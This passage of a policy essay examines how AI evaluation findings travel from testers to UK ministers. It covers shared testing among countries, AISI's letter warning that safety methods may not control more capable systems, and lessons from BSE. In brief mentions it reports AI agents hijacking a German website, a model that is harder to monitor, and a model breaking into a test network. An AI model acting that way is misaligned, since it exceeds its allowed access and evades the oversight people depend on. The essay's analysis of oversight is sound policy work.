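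Seven people in each country, or 28 in total, could therefore cover work that would take 84 if each country did everything itself. But a country's cyber specialists might not notice a weak biology test. The countries would need to exchange staff from time to time, and let the staff who read each report question its lead assessors before accepting it. They would also have to persuade developers to share unreleased models with four small governments.

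### Secrecy, access and national interests

Singapore's medicines regulator can read foreign reports in full, but AI testers often have good reason to keep their reports secret. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details.

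Wählisch points out that companies can also cite government testing without revealing the results. A small government might then learn only that AISI had tested a model, which is no evidence that the model is safe. When AISI arranges access, it could ask developers for permission to share full reports with named governments. Those governments would need security-cleared staff to read them.

When several governments rely on one institute, they are also all affected if it loses access to models. If ten governments had depended on AISI in autumn 2026, the American request to withhold new models from it would have cut off all ten. Even when access is secure, ten governments that accept the same AISI report share a single piece of evidence. Wählisch also notes that an institute may hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. If it did, governments relying on that institute would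 receive less critical assessments without knowing it.

National interests can affect the testing too. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American testing centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Every member probably does this to some extent, but the United States is home to most of the leading developers, which raises doubt about whether it would assess their models impartially. A French assessment of a Mistral model would raise the same doubt. Using two lead countries, as the EMA does, would help if at least one was not the developer's home.

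Countries also worry about different harms, so a government that relies entirely on other governments' assessments will get answers only to the questions those governments chose to ask. Kenya's fraud tasks, for example, covered phishing and impersonation. In the second joint test, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the choice of model could matter a great deal to people who use it in Kiswahili. A small government can check this itself, because it needs only the public version of each model and a few trained people who speak the language.

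## How technical findings reach the officials and ministers who decide

The minister who has to act on a model's test results will rarely read the test report, whoever tests the model. An official, usually a generalist, summarises it first. The summary can omit a sound finding's most important qualification, or fail to suggest what the government could do about the finding.

### From test report to ministerial choice

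In Britain a finding normally goes through five steps, although some of them may overlap.

| Step | What tends to get lost | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' report | Doubts that seemed too small to write down | The evidence |
| Statement of confidence | The reasons behind a word such as "likely" | A conclusion that other people can use |
| Official's advice | Caveats that do not fit on two pages | Options, costs and other departments' views |
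| Legal check | Options that no law allows | A decision that can survive a court case |
| Minister's choice | Anything too complicated to explain in public | Authority, and someone for voters to blame |

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a finding could change in small steps. The model broke into a hardened network, but its cyber safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. A short summary might say the model can break into well-protected companies. A minister might then tell an interviewer that anyone with a subscription could do it, although AISI had not tested the public version.

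Words for probability are especially easy to misread. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means a roughly 25% to 35% chance, but AI testers have not agreed on one.

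The official who writes the advice also adds information the specialists could not. A hacking test does not show which hospitals run old software, what replacing it would cost, or whether a public warning would make the developer less willing to share its next model. An experienced generalist knows which departments can answer these questions and how to get them to agree on a plan.

Lawyers then check whether the government has the power to do what the official proposes. If British ministers learned that an unreleased model was dangerous, no licensing law would let them block it, and they would probably have to ask the developer to wait.

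Ministers can also get the law wrong in public. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities), partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission risks a lawsuit but probably not a prosecution. The error mattered because Narayan was using the supposed ban to argue against a new bill.

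### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

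The directors were more definite about safety methods. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), their letter said that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but a developer's claim that they would control a much more capable model would be weak in the sense used earlier. Overall, the directors thought that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they again said they were highly uncertain.

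The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. He read out two passages from the letter, both including the words "highly uncertain". His office published the whole letter that afternoon, though technical warnings rarely reach the public so quickly or so completely.

The message still changed a little. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham remarked between the two passages that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed those words to AISI's letter. If the transcript is right, the prime minister's inference was reported as the specialists' finding within hours. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and left out the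 uncertainty AISI had expressed.

Burnham also used evidence from elsewhere in government, telling the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. A central office is needed to bring a figure like this together with a letter about AI research. A specialist would want to know whether attacks had increased that fast or victims had become better at recognising AI's involvement.

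Developers had influenced him too. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on AISI's letter. He also told the committee that some people in the labs thought governments needed to intervene. AISI's letter was therefore one of several things that persuaded him, and it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

### The four principles and what followed

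Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** developers build AI to benefit society and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

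The first principle is the hardest to put into practice. If AISI is right about current safety methods, nobody can yet show that a much more capable model would meet that principle. Governments could start on transparency and verification sooner, because these mostly require developers to share information and access they already have.

This policy predates the letter, which gave it more urgency and a public justification. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that Burnham wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an agreement on AI. Byrne writes that his committee had set out many of the same principles in a report two weeks before the hearing.

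Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. That gives it only weeks, far less time than the IAEA takes to develop a nuclear safety standard. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit in November 2027.

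The government has been more cautious about changing the law. A cyber security bill before Parliament would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the announcement proposed no similar duty for AI developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement before they introduce an AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.

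According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Narayan advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". This is reasonable advice about cyber attacks, such as the one that had just disrupted Britain's work and pensions department, but it has little to do with AISI's warning about whether developers will be able to control their models.

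The international plan also faces obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable.

### Formal alerts and chief scientific advisers

AISI's letter worked quickly because the prime minister wanted to hear its message. His office probably knew the letter was coming, since the announcement and an explanatory article by AISI came out the same day. A less interested prime minister could have chosen not to publish the letter.

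The EU's scientific panel has a more formal route. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must give the panel's reasons and the relevant facts. Once the Commission has informed a board of national representatives, it can use its powers to investigate.

The panel can send an alert without a politician's invitation, and there would be a record if an official ignored it. But the Act does not oblige the Commission to investigate, and an alert must concern a particular model. The panel could use one to report that a model can break into company networks, but not to raise the concern in AISI's letter, which described an uncertain trend across several developers. A government needs both a formal channel for specific dangers and a way for specialists to raise broader concerns.

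Britain also has chief scientific advisers. The government appointed its first in 1964, and most departments now have their own, often a senior academic who serves for a few years. These advisers can speak directly to ministers and are supposed to challenge weak evidence before ministers see it. An adviser who is a chemist or an epidemiologist may be unable to judge an AI evaluation alone, but will usually know what good evidence looks like and whom to ask.

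Ministers may not welcome advice even from specialists who have access to them. In 2009 the home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the government's drugs advisory council, after he publicly criticised government policy on cannabis. The government then published principles under which ministers should respect advisers' independence and publicly explain any decision that goes against scientific advice. AISI's specialists would benefit from a similar rule, which would be a small burden on ministers who had a good explanation for their decisions.

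### How officials misread the advice on BSE

A careful warning can get lost, as happened with BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1988 the British government asked a small group led by Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, whether the disease could harm people. The group reported in February 1989 that the risk appeared remote, but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong about this.

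Lord Phillips's public inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that people had repeatedly cited Southwood's report as a scientific finding that beef was safe, and had overlooked the warning. The scientists were partly responsible, because they had assumed that others would take sensible precautions but had not made this clear. Readers could therefore take "remote" to mean that precautions were unnecessary. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal human brain disease, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

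One decision by a generalist minister protected the public better than the scientists' recommendation. Southwood's group had advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle offal out of baby food. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, who was not a scientist, went further and banned the riskiest kinds from all human food. But the government played down the ban's importance for health, and slaughterhouses did not always apply it carefully.

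AISI's letter was much harder to mistake for reassurance because it stated its uncertainty twice. Readers could still take "highly uncertain" to mean there is nothing to act on yet. Advisers can reduce this risk by putting their recommended precautions in the same sentence as the probability, which makes it harder to quote one without the other.

### How much a generalist needs to know

A minister's adviser needs to understand that failing to find a danger is not the same as having evidence of safety, that a test of one version of a model may not apply to another, and that a developer's current safeguards may fail on a more capable model. The adviser can understand these points without knowing how to train a model, and can use them to ask what the testers could not examine and what result would have changed their minds.

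The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, is written at about the right level for officials. It explains that AI agents now write code and run experiments for AI companies, while people still set research priorities and judge the results. It also says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. An official who read only this could have questioned the claim that AI was certain to start building itself.

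Officials can easily check that they have understood a finding by explaining it back to the specialists in plain words before the advice goes to the minister. The specialists then correct any mistakes. They would have caught a summary of Southwood's report that left out the warning.

AISI has also trained officials in other departments. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that training he developed with a colleague had reached more than 400 civil servants and was in high demand. That is equal to only about 1% of the policy profession. If these officials change posts every two and a half years on average, about 160 will move each year. Some will take useful knowledge to departments that lack it, but their old teams will have to train replacements. There seems to be no published evidence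 on whether the training has improved decisions.

Exercises can test this more directly. In 2016 the UK government ran Exercise Cygnus, in which ministers and officials responded to a simulated flu pandemic. It exposed serious weaknesses, but the public inquiry into Covid-19 later found that the government had failed to act on many of its lessons. An AI exercise could give officials a realistic safety case with a hidden fault, such as a test of the wrong model version, and record how many noticed it. The results would be useful only if someone were required to act on them.

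Another option is to pair a generalist leader with a technical deputy. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, was a career civil servant with a history degree, and its technical director, Ian Levy, was a computer scientist. Under them, the centre explained to ministers that it had only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment but could still manage the risk. This is only one successful partnership, and the centre could also draw on GCHQ's expertise.

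The right specialist also has to be allowed into the meeting. A researcher who has not lived in Britain long enough to get security clearance may have to rely on a cleared colleague to explain a test to ministers, which adds another step where the meaning can change.

### Is political will the real bottleneck?

Some critics think governments already know enough to regulate AI and choose not to. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) provides evidence for this view. In early September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its earlier models. The Senate was in recess until mid-month, and Congress was doing little to pass AI bills.

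Britain's ministers decided to seek an international agreement before changing the law, and more specialists would probably not have changed that decision. The ministers already had one of the world's best testing institutes, whose directors had warned them in writing that safety methods might not keep up. There are respectable reasons for the decision, since a British law could not stop a company from training a dangerous model in California.

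Will and expertise are harder to separate in other cases. OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks and kept it quiet, so politicians could not have responded sooner. Findings can also create political will, as Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide did in 1962.

Political interest can also grow faster than a government can hire. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. Filling a senior specialist post can take well over a year, as it did at the EU AI Office. A government that waits for public demand before building expertise may rush through a law that nobody is able to enforce, or rely on developers to tell it what the law should say.

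Expertise is therefore worth building before politicians want to use it, but it cannot make them act. Publishing findings helps somewhat, because ministers then have to explain their inaction to people who have read the same warning.

### Does a small circle steer policy?

The specialists who advise ministers know each other, have worked for the same few companies and may make the same mistakes. Jade Leung helped to run AISI while advising the prime minister. This let the institute's findings reach the prime minister unusually directly, but it also meant that the person best placed to question AISI's work was partly responsible for it. When she stepped back, the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course". Choosing someone from outside AISI and the developers would provide more of a check.

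Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to a prime minister, faced a more direct conflict. He took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In the House of Commons letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from being shared, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal.

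A narrow circle of advisers could mislead ministers even if none of them had a conflict of interest. The Covid-19 inquiry found that ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion before the pandemic, and that groupthink had often weakened the advice. In AI, specialists who worry mainly about losing control of future models might give too little attention to existing harms. Former employees of AI developers might trust their old colleagues' methods too readily.

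Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would leave few people who understand frontier models. AISI's record also gives some reassurance, because it has published findings that were awkward for developers and that outsiders can check, whereas CAISSI has stopped publishing. The letter's repeated statements of uncertainty do not look like an attempt to push ministers towards a fixed conclusion.

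The inquiry recommended that governments regularly use outside "red teams" to challenge official advice. For AI, such a team could include statisticians, safety engineers from other industries and researchers who doubt that AI progress will continue at its current pace. AISI could also report disagreement among its own scientists. In joint assessments by American intelligence agencies, an agency that rejects the main conclusion can record its reasons. Telling a prime minister that a third of AISI's senior scientists disagreed with a warning would be more informative than just calling it "highly uncertain".
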